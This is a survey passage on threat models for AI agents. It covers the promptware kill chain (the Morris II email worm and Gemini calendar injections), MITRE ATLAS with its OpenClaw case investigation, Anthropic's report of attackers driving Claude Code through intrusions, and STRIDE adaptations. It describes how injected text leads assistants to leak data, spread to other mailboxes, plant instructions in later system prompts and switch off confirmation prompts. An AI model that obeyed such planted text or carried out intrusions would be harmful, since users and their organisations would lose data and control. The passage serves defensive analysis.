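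SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported in January that Miggo Security had put an instruction in a calendar invitation's description and used Gemini to access private meeting details. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the method worked despite the changes Google had made after the first calendar attack. Google has since blocked the new method too.

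### Morris II

In March 2024 Nassi and two colleagues demonstrated Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. It targets email assistants that search old messages for help in drafting new ones. The attack starts with an email containing an instruction that uses role-play to get the assistant to comply. The email stays in the mailbox, and when the assistant later retrieves it while drafting a message, the instruction makes the assistant copy the instruction and some of the user's private data into the draft. Once the user sends the message, the recipient's assistant can repeat the process.

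Morris II is the clearest case of lateral movement in promptware, since its text reaches new victims with no further work by the attacker. Brodt and his co-authors describe this as a shift from one victim per injection to many. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the researchers tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose email became public. It treats the result only as evidence that such a worm is feasible, since nobody has reported Morris II spreading among real users. To spread, the worm needs recipients with similar assistants, a search that happens to retrieve the poisoned message, and a user who sends the draft without noticing what is in it.

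*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a later worm that uses a language model to plan its own break-ins. In seven-day runs on a test network, it gained elevated access to 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. It also used published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that had become public after the model's training ended. Unlike Morris II, which needs a victim's assistant to misuse, this worm brings its own model and attacks ordinary software flaws. It also explores unfamiliar systems and chooses its next move accordingly, which promptware has hardly ever done in public.

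### Counting the stages

Brodt and his co-authors studied 36 incidents and papers from February 2023 to January 2026. Their abstract gives the number of attacks that cross four or more stages as at least 21, while their introduction gives it as 15. A count from their table gives 22 such attacks. The 15 probably refers only to the last period, for which the table's count is also 15.

| Period | Entries | Mean number of stages | Four or more stages | With persistence | With lateral movement |
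|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3.8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 4.0 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 36 | 3.8 | 22 | 17 | 11 |

"The Promptware Kill Chain" concludes that attacks have steadily covered more of the chain. The mean number of stages per attack does rise, but almost all of the increase comes between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure is based on only three entries. After 2024 the mean rises by a fifth of a stage. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% afterwards, but two more such attacks in 2024 would have made the earlier share higher. No attack has more than five stages, and Morris II already had five in March 2024. Persistence and lateral movement have both become somewhat more common, which is plausible because developers have been adding memory and tools to their products.

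The figures also depend on what counts as persistence. In nine entries, including the calendar attack and Morris II, persistence means that the poisoned message or document stays where the attacker put it, which could equally be counted as part of initial access. If these cases are not counted as persistence, the means for the last two periods fall to 3.5 and 3.7, and the number of attacks with four or more stages drops from 22 to 17.

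The two stages added in February rarely appear: reconnaissance in one attack, and command and control in two. In two more attacks, the attacker used an injected prompt to run code and then installed conventional malware with its own control channel. The paper does not count that channel as command and control because it works outside the model. The five-stage version would therefore describe 33 of the 36 attacks equally well.

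Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes his findings on a blog, is responsible for 12 of the 36 entries. Nassi co-wrote three, all with five stages, including the only example of reconnaissance. The trend therefore partly reflects what a small group of researchers set out to demonstrate, and they had good reason to attempt something more elaborate each time.

Only one of the 36 appears to be an attack in which somebody took real money. In November 2024 a person persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000, but this was part of a public game in which players competed to do so. The rest are demonstrations by researchers, security companies and journalists, many of them against widely used products. They show that the attacks work but provide very little evidence of what criminals do. Criminals may be starting to adopt these attacks.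 *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents in this way.

### Does breaking one link still stop the attack?

In Lockheed Martin's kill chain, each stage made the next possible, so breaking one link was enough to stop an attack. For example, malicious code cannot run on a machine it never reached. ATT&CK's tactics, by contrast, are goals that an intruder may pursue in almost any order or skip. "The Promptware Kill Chain" takes most of its names from ATT&CK and its central metaphor from Lockheed Martin, and the two are hard to combine.

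"The Promptware Kill Chain" treats reconnaissance and command and control as optional, and persistence as necessary only for command and control. An attack needs only initial access and a harmful final action. Fourteen of the 36 entries have no stages beyond these two and privilege escalation, which eleven of them include. A defence that made persistence impossible would not have affected any of the fourteen.

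Breaking the chain in the middle, at lateral movement, would have ruled out the worse calendar attack but left the attacker with a lesser one. If Google had made it impossible for a calendar entry to set off another application, the phone would not have opened Zoom and broadcast the user. But Nassi and colleagues also used an invitation to make the assistant delete a meeting, which required no lateral movement because the tool belonged to the calendar agent itself.

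That leaves the first and last links. Schneier and colleagues tell defenders to assume that "initial access will occur", which is reasonable given the poor record of filters and training. The last link is more promising, because ordinary software can block an action whatever the model outputs. A company that stops its office assistant from sending anything while it handles outside mail prevents every theft by email, however many stages the attack has. David C's advice leads to much the same restriction without using a kill chain.

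Breaking one link does stop an attack when the stages lie along a single route. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a traceable token in hostile text and followed it through four stages in 950 agent runs. Every model took in the text, and they differed only in what happened afterwards. A later version of the paper attributes resilience partly to pipeline design, such as where the agent that writes to storage sits and whether a defence covers the channel the attack uses. If an agent can get text only from one other agent, cleaning that text on the way protects everything downstream. A developer can find the necessary links in such a system by following the data, but has to do so separately for each system.

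Several imperfect defences may still be worth having. If three defences each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But when a single sentence serves as injection, override and lasting implant, wording that gets past one defence may well get past the next. The paper acknowledges this problem for systems that require several models to agree before acting, since the models can all make the same mistake.

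Lockheed Martin's other argument, that reused tools help defenders recognise intruders, is also weaker here because prompts are easy to change. Nassi and colleagues call their prompts polymorphic because endless wordings produce the same result, and an attacker can reach more victims by sending more invitations. Defenders can still recognise the ordinary infrastructure around the prompt, such as the server that receives stolen data. Google's stricter treatment of links is an older kind of defence, aimed at this infrastructure.

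### Using the chain to plan defences

*The Promptware Kill Chain* presents the chain as a tool for thinking, not a rigid taxonomy, so an attack that skips or merges stages does not refute it. The chain is mainly useful for comparing applications by how far an attack could go. An office assistant that only summarises mail and has no memory or other tools offers an attacker much less than one that keeps memories, writes to colleagues and runs code. Both are open to injection, and a test for injection alone might give them the same score.

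The number of stages in an attack is a poor guide to its severity. *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats running the attacker's code on the victim's system as the worst outcome, because it can start an entirely new intrusion. Five of the paper's 36 entries end that way, and they average 3.6 stages, slightly below the mean for the whole table. An assistant that can run code can be a serious danger even if it has no memory and no connection to other agents.

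The paper sorts 21 kinds of defence by the stages they address. The main ones are:

| Stage | Examples of defences |
|---|---|
| Initial access | Filters; making a plan before reading outside text; handling instructions and data with separate models |
| Privilege escalation | Training against jailbreaks; marking outside text; requiring several models to agree |
| Reconnaissance | None |
| Persistence | Asking the user before saving a memory; cleaning stored documents; resetting the system regularly |
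| Command and control | Filters on the text that the assistant fetches |
| Lateral movement | Detecting output that copies its input; giving each step only the tools it needs; isolating components |
| Actions on objective | Checking each action against a policy; running actions in a sealed environment; monitoring for unusual behaviour |

Developers have focused their defences mostly on the first two stages, and the paper identifies only three kinds of defence each for command and control and for lateral movement. Schneier and colleagues advise "constraining reconnaissance", but the paper lists no means of doing it. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because only one attack in 36 used reconnaissance and an assistant with few tools has little to reveal.

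Most of the listed defences only make an attack less likely or limit the damage. The paper classes three as capable of outright prevention, at least in some forms: separating instructions from data, enforcing fixed policies, and running actions in a sealed environment. It concludes that strong prevention always makes a system harder to use. Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of CaMeL, the paper's example of using separate models, support this. Asking the user to confirm each risky action affects usability less, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

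### Criticism and later use

*Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, a response to the January version by the security company Kodem, welcomes the attention to whole systems but argues that the paper leans too heavily on the malware analogy and is too vague about the architectural controls that prevent harm. The second criticism has less force against the February version, which lists many defences, but the first still applies. Defenders can isolate and delete malware, and people who think of promptware in that way may look for a bad file when the problem is that the assistant will act on any sufficiently persuasive text. If a defender deletes the invitation from the calendar, the assistant can still act on the next one.

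*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) keeps the stages but drops the fixed sequence, stating that stages are optional and need not run in order. It divides an injected text into components such as its carrier, concealment and payload, and maps these to the stages for analysts and testers to use. It calls the chain "an operational view, not a second anatomy". If stages can be skipped or reordered, the chain is a list of things to look for, much like a short version of ATT&CK, and breaking one link may not stop the attack.

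*SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, gives some support to the promptware paper's argument that "prompt injection" is too narrow a term. It sets out to catalogue the ways of wording and disguising an injection, and compares its categories with that paper's. The early stages of the kill chain have counterparts in the catalogue, but most of the later ones do not, because persistence, lateral movement and data theft depend on what the application stores and connects to. A tester who worked only from a list of wordings could find every way into the office assistant and still not know whether a poisoned email would reach the rest of the company.

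NVIDIA drew up a rival chain in *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*. It starts from the principle "Assume prompt injection" and then looks for places to interrupt what follows. Stanford University (2026) opened a security workshop in June with Nassi's talk on the promptware chain, and the August analysis that discusses Morris II also uses that chain, in its five-stage form.

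*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) proposes six stages for attacks on personal AI agents, which act on a user's own computer. Five come directly from ATT&CK. The researchers named the sixth "context manipulation" because they found no equivalent in ATT&CK. In this stage, an attacker's text distorts the information the model is working from, so that it calls tools on the attacker's behalf although no malicious code has run. Brodt and his co-authors divide this stage between initial access and privilege escalation, which makes it easier for a network defender to recognise but suggests that the attacker has broken through two barriers, when in the office assistant there may have been only one.

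## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of attacks on AI

The researchers who named "context manipulation" found no equivalent in ATT&CK, but MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), had a close one. In September 2025, ATLAS added "AI agent context poisoning", in which an attacker plants text that changes how an agent behaves from then on.

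*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, dates the first version of ATLAS to October 2020, when it was called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE built it with Microsoft and other contributors. Until then, descriptions of attacks on machine-learning (ML) systems were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own terms. MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in 2021.

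One of the guide's examples, also from 2020, is the kind of attack the matrix was made to describe. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to test them, targeted an internal model that allotted cloud computing resources automatically. The team sent the model enough queries to train a working copy from its answers. It then looked for inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the original approve resources it should have refused. The team never touched the code, so there was no software flaw to number and patch. ATLAS calls making the copy "model extraction" and fooling the original "evasion".

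### Borrowed columns and new ones

ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK, with tactics as columns and techniques beneath them. In October 2021 it had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The other two, now called "AI model access" and "AI attack staging", reflect differences between attacking a model and breaking into a network.

AI model access covers the level of access an attacker has to the model. Someone who can only send queries to a public service has fewer options than someone who has a copy of the model's weights. An ordinary intruder has to steal access, but many companies sell access to their models, so the attacker may be a customer. AI attack staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on, crafting adversarial examples or building a back door to plant in a model. Attackers can do much of this on their own computers, where the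 defender can't see it.

The catalogue has grown quickly since 2025, mostly through new entries under existing columns. In the table below, the first two rows come from MITRE's release notes, the third from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and the fourth from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
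| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 |

In August 2026 the training organisation EC-Council still reported 57 case studies, along with 35 mitigations. It also reported 170 techniques, a figure that evidently includes sub-techniques, so counts quoted from the same release can differ by 70%. ATLAS had one case study for every two techniques in 2021 and only slightly more in 2026, so the two have grown at about the same rate, although a single case usually involves several techniques.

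The tactics ATLAS copied from ATT&CK also need updating when ATT&CK changes. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's "defense evasion" tactic into two, "stealth" and "defense impairment". A month later, ATLAS still had the old tactic, according to CyberDefenders' guide. A company that uses both catalogues therefore has to translate between them, even for tactics that started out identical.

### One entry and the people who write them

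The supplier's email best fits the entry "exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation". The following version combines the security vendor Zenity's description with details from a February report by MITRE (2026).

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Tactic | Exfiltration, or getting data out |
| Description | The attacker uses a prompt to make an agent call a tool that can send or write something. The stolen data travels inside an action that looks legitimate, such as an email, an edited document, an updated customer record or a generated image. |
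| Maturity | Realized |
| Mitigations | Human approval of the agent's actions; guardrails (checks on what goes into and comes out of a model); restricting tool calls when the agent is handling untrusted data |
| Added | September 2025 |

An analyst investigating a theft from the office assistant could use this entry to name what happened, find similar cases and see which kinds of defence to consider. The third mitigation is close to David C's recommendation to reduce a model's privileges while it processes text from outsiders. The entry does not specify how to restrict the tools or how well restricting them works.

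Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, had already published its own catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix, and worked with MITRE to adapt material from it for ATLAS. Of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE lists as new in September 2025, 14 came from this collaboration. Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026, drawing attention to agents that operate web browsers. The company benefits when a respected catalogue lists more ways to attack agents. This commercial interest affects which parts of the catalogue are filled first, but it does not make the entries wrong, and Zenity's researchers know the subject well.

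*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 other companies that contributed through a MITRE project begun in 2024. They include security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, and banks and manufacturers that mainly need to defend themselves. The project helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Anyone can propose an entry through the website, and MITRE now publishes updates monthly.

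### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

ATT&CK mainly records techniques that intruders have been seen using. ATLAS could not have begun that way, because for years most known attacks on AI came from researchers. Its columns look like ATT&CK's, but a technique listed in them may never have been used against a victim.

Since September 2025 each technique has carried a label for the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE defines three levels:

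- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The labels show that only some of the case studies record harm by hostile outsiders, though the phrase "case study" can suggest that all of them do. CyberDefenders describes them as real attacks on real systems, as opposed to hypotheticals. One case of harm by outsiders dates from 2016, when users fed coordinated abuse to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. In the attack on the cloud allocation model, Microsoft was testing itself, so it counts as a demonstration under MITRE's definitions.

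The entry above comes from MITRE's OpenClaw report, which has a table with 14 rows of techniques. Three are labelled "realized": two kinds of supply-chain compromise, and exfiltration through an agent's tools. The other 11 are labelled "demonstrated", and none is merely "feasible". MITRE chose these techniques because they bear on one product, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in ATLAS. Nearly every entry in the promptware table was also a demonstration.

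The labels are less informative about likelihood. A technique becomes "realized" after one incident and has the same label after a thousand. MITRE nevertheless suggests using maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". This is a reasonable first guess when nothing better exists, since attackers probably copy what has already worked. But maturity also depends on which attacks are noticed and reported. Researchers publish their demonstrations, while a company whose assistant has leaked its contracts may never notice the leak or may choose not to disclose it.

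### Four OpenClaw cases in ten days

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer, with access to files, messages and other applications. In early 2026 security researchers found one problem after another with it. On 9 February MITRE published a rapid investigation of four cases:

1. On 25 January a researcher identified hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from the agent's configuration file, and used the chat interface to make the agent run its skills (add-ons that extend what it can do). This gave the researcher full control of the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent was running.
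2. On 26 January researchers showed that they could hide a malicious prompt in a skill on ClawdHub, a site where developers share them. It allowed them to run code on the user's system. They also exploited flaws in the site to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
3. On 1 February a researcher reported an attack that needed only one click on a link. The web page connected to the agent through the user's browser and changed the agent's settings. The attacker could then switch off requests for confirmation, escape the container and run commands on the computer itself. The flaw received a CVE number.
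4. On 3 February researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could imitate the markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model then called a tool that ran a script, and the script planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts. From then on, an attacker could send new commands from a remote server.

MITRE mapped the steps in each case to ATLAS techniques and drew all four routes on one graph. The most common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. The graph lets a defender compare attacks that otherwise look quite different. It also shows how much the model's role varied. The first case began with an interface that should not have been exposed and the third with a web flaw, whereas the fourth depended on deceiving the model.

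The report announces seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", which is hard to reconcile with its statement that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. Several in its table, including context poisoning and changes to an agent's configuration, had been in ATLAS since September. Others, such as "drive-by compromise" and "escape to host", are established ATT&CK names. The novelty is mostly in the combination of features. A program with broad access to a computer takes instructions from websites, messages and strangers' add-ons, and stores them all in the same memory without recording which to trust.

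Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team "deduced chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". A chokepoint is a step that attacks have to pass through, so blocking it would stop many of them. The older kill chain model was meant to offer the same advantage, but four cases are little evidence that these techniques are chokepoints.

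One problem is that all four cases came from researchers, who look for attacks that are new and make a point, whereas criminals want attacks that make money. The cases are therefore not direct evidence of what adversaries rely on. Four cases would also be too few even if they were a random selection of real attacks, because a technique used in only 47% of attacks would still appear in all four about one time in 20. These cases were not a random selection, since they came from ten days of intense attention to a single product, during which researchers were reading each other's work.

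Attacks can also succeed without the most common steps. In MITRE's summary, the one-click attack involved no injected prompt, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped it. Restricting the agent's tools would not have protected the credentials in the first case, because they were readable in a file.

The design of the system gives defenders a better reason to treat tools as a chokepoint than a count of cases does. If an attack works by deceiving the model, any harm beyond the model's own text has to come through a tool or other software that acts on that text. MITRE had less to offer against the three main steps of the one-click attack, which are changes to the agent's configuration, malicious links and escape to the host. It listed the mitigation for each as "still under investigation".

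MITRE describes the investigation as the first in a series, and it was meant partly to be quick. It gave defenders a useful list of things to check six days after the latest case. "Recurring techniques" would be a more accurate term for what it found than "chokepoints".

### Attacks on AI and attacks made with AI

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. When an attacker uses AI against an ordinary network, the behaviour belongs in ATT&CK, because the logins, commands and file thefts on the victim's computers look the same whether a person or an AI carries them out.

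The clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers, whom the company calls GTG-1002, compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a version of Linux made for security testing and connected it to freely available hacking tools. According to Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, the agent ran commands itself, interpreted the results and decided what to do next during reconnaissance, exploitation, movement across networks and data theft.

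Guru and colleagues later compared the campaign with the others in their study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, and received the maximum risk score of 100. Several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30 techniques. All of the study's 13,873 observations fitted a category in ATT&CK, but ATT&CK had no entry for a program choosing and linking the steps by itself.

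Part of this contrast follows from how Anthropic built the score, which adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. An attacker who hands most of the work to a model will therefore score highly regardless of the number of techniques. Across all accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the score. The kind of technique was more informative. Only 54 accounts used a model to help move through a network they had already entered, and these averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group.

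Whether ATT&CK should have an entry for autonomy depends on what people want from the catalogue. Knowing that a model made a suspicious remote login does little to help an analyst write a rule to detect it, but helps much more in deciding how quickly the security team must respond, since an agent can go from one step to the next without waiting for its operator. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK might capture this behaviour.

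Version 20 of ATT&CK followed on 13 October. MITRE says its additions for business systems include "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques, and it added a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The total number of techniques for business systems, whether related to AI or not, had risen by only five since April, so AI remains a small part of the catalogue among techniques. The term "AI-focused" suggests that ATT&CK now covers some of the AI that companies run, as well as the AI that attackers bring with them.

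The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK is not tidy, because some attacks use techniques from both. If attackers have to get past a model's refusals before it will help them break into a network, they use an ATLAS technique on the model and then ATT&CK techniques on the victim. The one-click attack on OpenClaw happened in the opposite order, starting with a web flaw and ending with control of an agent. MITRE links the tactics that the two catalogues share, so an analyst can describe either attack as one sequence. Government guidance on incidents has to make a similar distinction between AI as target and AI as source, which affects who responds.

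### What critics find missing

The most detailed criticism of ATLAS comes from a competitor, Cisco. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) object in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, pays too little attention to harmful content and does not prescribe controls. They also find gaps in its treatment of systems that combine text with images or sound, and of groups of agents. Their table rates several frameworks on seven dimensions that Cisco chose. ATLAS receives one "yes", two "partials" and four "noes", while Cisco's own framework receives seven "yeses".

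The complaint that ATLAS lists only documented attacks is partly fair, since ATT&CK lags behind attackers for the same reason. But ATLAS can list an attack before anyone has used it against a real target, because a laboratory result is enough for the "feasible" label. It excludes only attacks that nobody has yet made work, and listing those would make it harder to tell which threats deserve attention now. MITRE has also shortened the delay with monthly updates and rapid investigations.

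Cisco's "no" for coverage of groups of agents and tools looks too harsh, and "partial" would have been fairer. When the report appeared in December 2025, ATLAS already had Zenity's techniques and an older one for misusing an agent's tools. It had much less on agents deceiving one another, which is how the planted instruction got through in the three-agent experiment.

Cisco's framework lists 25 categories of harmful content, from child abuse and weapons to profanity and unauthorised financial advice. ATLAS describes how someone gets past a model's safeguards, and largely leaves out what the model then produces. A company that runs a public chatbot needs to think about both. But if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a patient who asked an honest question, there may be no attacker whose technique ATLAS could record. MITRE would have to change the scope of ATLAS to include Cisco's categories.

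ATLAS does not prescribe controls. It lists mitigations (26 in September 2025 and 35 in 2026), but these are suggestions, and companies vary so much that a fixed list of requirements would suit few of them. The more serious weakness is that a mitigation's name doesn't show how strong it is. "Generative AI guardrails" appears beside six of the 14 techniques in the OpenClaw table. Filters did badly against Nasr and colleagues' persistent attackers, but a reader of the table could give a filter the same weight as a rule that stops the agent from calling tools.

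Other assessments are more favourable. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) compares ATLAS with several guides and databases and considers it more suitable for daily security work than the guides, because companies can feed it directly into the systems they use to share threat information. The paper also repeats a claim that a dataset bearing ATLAS's name records 500 attacks. ATLAS itself had 57 case studies two months later, so that figure should not be taken as the number of attacks MITRE has documented. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, lists the catalogue under "Assess" and values it as a shared vocabulary, arguing that without one, teams tend to overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise".

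### Coverage as a score

Using a catalogue can itself become a checkbox exercise. Security teams often chart their defences by colouring a technique green on a copy of the ATT&CK table if they have a rule to detect it. Managers like these charts because they reduce a complicated question to a percentage. In 2018, Strom and colleagues warned against using ATT&CK this way, and MITRE has since tried to measure what the charts don't show.

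*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) points out that an intruder can usually carry out a technique in several ways. For example, an intruder can schedule a task on Windows through the command line, a PowerShell script, a task file or a direct change to the registry. A rule that watches the command line may miss the other methods, but it still turns the technique's box on the heatmap green. Feffer's team therefore counts the distinct methods that a company's rules can detect. If the rules detect two of eight known methods, coverage is 2/8.

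Two further measures describe a rule's quality. Robustness is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid. A rule that looks for a particular filename has little robustness, since renaming the file defeats it. Precision is how well the signal separates attacks from normal work. The two can conflict, because actions an intruder cannot avoid are often ones employees also perform all day. Two companies can both mark the same technique green and have very different chances of noticing an attack.

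MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied the method to 144 published detection rules for Windows, and then to the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group. According to the Center's *Blog Posts* page, the second study showed that high technique coverage can hide gaps in the methods detected and in the quality of the rules. The team drew up its list of methods from ATT&CK's examples and a public collection of tests, with a language model helping to sort them, so a score of 8/8 would mean only that the rules catch every method on the list.

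All of this applies even more strongly to ATLAS. Windows offers a limited number of ways to schedule a task, but an attacker can phrase an injected instruction in endless ways, so nobody can calculate what fraction of them a defence covers. A company can, however, count the routes by which outside text reaches its assistant. If the office assistant reads email, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages, and a filter checks only the email, the company has covered one route in four.

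Robustness and precision carry over more easily. A filter for suspicious wording depends on text that the attacker controls. An attacker who wants to receive the contracts by email will find it harder to avoid a log of the messages the assistant sends, but nearly all of those messages will be innocent. A rule that flags a contract sent to a new recipient soon after the assistant has read outside mail would do better on both counts.

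A percentage for the whole of ATLAS would be misleading in other ways too. It would give a laboratory result the same weight as an attack that criminals have carried out. It would include techniques for fooling malware detectors, which do not matter to a company that only runs an office assistant. A defender could never truthfully mark some techniques as covered, because it cannot detect, for example, an attacker training a copy of a model on a private computer. A company could also raise its percentage by buying rules for the techniques that are easy to detect, without becoming any safer from a hostile supplier.

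The maturity filter that Cunningham and Dotter describe helps with the first of these problems because it lets a team begin with techniques that have worked outside the laboratory. They also describe playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Running a playbook shows whether the defences stop the attack and whether anyone notices it. MITRE's researchers originally created ATT&CK for the same kind of exercise.

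## STRIDE and the OWASP lists applied to an AI agent

A team still designing a product can hardly work through ATLAS's hundred or so techniques one by one, so many teams start from a short checklist. STRIDE, Microsoft's 1999 list of six kinds of threat, produces a sensible first set of threats for the office assistant.

| Category | A threat to the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger imitates a known supplier, and the assistant replies as if the supplier had written |
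| Tampering | Someone alters a shared price list, and the assistant quotes the wrong price |
| Repudiation | A message goes out in the employee's name, and no log shows whether the employee asked for it |
| Information disclosure | The assistant includes one client's terms in a reply to another |
| Denial of service | A flood of long emails uses up the month's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | A junior employee gets the payroll by asking an assistant that runs with a director's access |

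Ordinary measures help with all of these. The company can verify senders, restrict who edits the price list, keep logs, cap spending and give each employee's assistant only that employee's access.

### Three cases that fit badly

Since STRIDE's categories are meant to suggest remedies, a category fits well if it leads the team to a measure that would actually help.

Suppose the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it by sending the supplier a contract that the employee is allowed to send. The result is information disclosure, but the usual remedies of access control and encryption don't prevent this, because the assistant is allowed to both open the file and send it. The team could also call this spoofing, since the assistant treats the supplier's text as the employee's, or tampering with the context window. Elevation of privilege comes closest to suggesting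 a useful remedy, reducing the assistant's access while it reads outside mail, but the label doesn't fit exactly because nobody's recorded permissions have changed. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* argues that many of the most damaging scenarios involve an agent doing something it was technically allowed to do.

In another case, an email gets the assistant to save a note that a supplier's bank details have changed, and three weeks later the assistant uses the note to prepare a payment. The standard remedy for this kind of tampering is to stop unauthorised people from writing to the memory, but the assistant is authorised to write to its own. Recording where each memory came from would help more, and a team might think of that under repudiation. STRIDE can lead a team to the memory store if it appears on their diagram, but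 a list of threats to each component doesn't connect the email to the payment.

A confident false answer is the hardest failure to place in STRIDE. The employee asks how much notice a contract requires, the assistant answers 30 days, and the contract requires 90. Nobody has impersonated anyone, altered or leaked data, or gained privileges, and the assistant is working normally. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat allowed for accidents, but none of their six categories covers this one. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) lists "faulty outputs" under denial of service, on the grounds that they disrupt the system. That classification would point a team towards spare capacity and traffic limits, but the employee needs a link to the clause.

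### Changing the categories

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe use of tools and subversion of a model's reasoning. The hidden instruction and the altered memory both belong in A, so a team using the list is unlikely to forget them. But the original categories mostly describe what an attack does, while A describes the kind of system it exploits, so the stolen contract now falls under both A and information disclosure. The attacks in A also need such different defences that the label gives little guidance on what to build. The list still has no obvious place for a false answer that no attacker caused.

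ASTRIDE is also an automated tool. Three models that can read images each examine a diagram of the system and list threats, and a language model merges their lists. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams with labelled threats, keeping a sixth of them for testing. They report how closely the models reproduced the labels. This measure cannot reveal threats that the labels omit, and synthetic diagrams are probably tidier than the ones real teams draw.

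Language models may not yet be reliable enough for threat modelling. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well general and domain-adapted models classify threats to 5G networks under STRIDE. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent and too small to make threat modelling reliable.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep six categories and change what they mean:

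- Spoofing becomes impersonating a trusted model.
- Tampering becomes poisoning a model or its data.
- Repudiation becomes losing track of where an output came from.
- Information disclosure becomes recovering training data by querying a model.
- Denial of service becomes exhausting computing resources.
- Elevation of privilege becomes bypassing a model's safety training.

These meanings include attacks that a team used to ordinary software might miss, but taken literally they leave out threats that plain STRIDE covers. A contract attached to the wrong email is not training data, so it no longer counts as information disclosure. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz class indirect prompt injection as a bypass of safety training, although injected instructions could make the office assistant send a contract without breaking any safety rule.

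The method uses these categories in a six-phase assessment: define the scope, list the assets, model the threats, look for vulnerabilities, attack the system and report. The assessor rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. A score of 20 or more is critical. In the one case study, the researchers tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% succeeded. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around emails, 15% succeeded. The risk score fell from 20 to 10 because they lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2.

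That fall shows the two defences worked against those prompts. It is weak evidence for the framework, because nobody assessed the same chatbot with plain STRIDE or with no framework, and a competent tester might well have chosen the same defences. Nasr and colleagues found that marking text in a prompt failed against attackers who adapted to it. The percentages also look rounded, since 15% of the 30 trials in one category would be 4.5 successes. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they have only one sandbox case and that the scoring depends heavily on the assessor's judgement.

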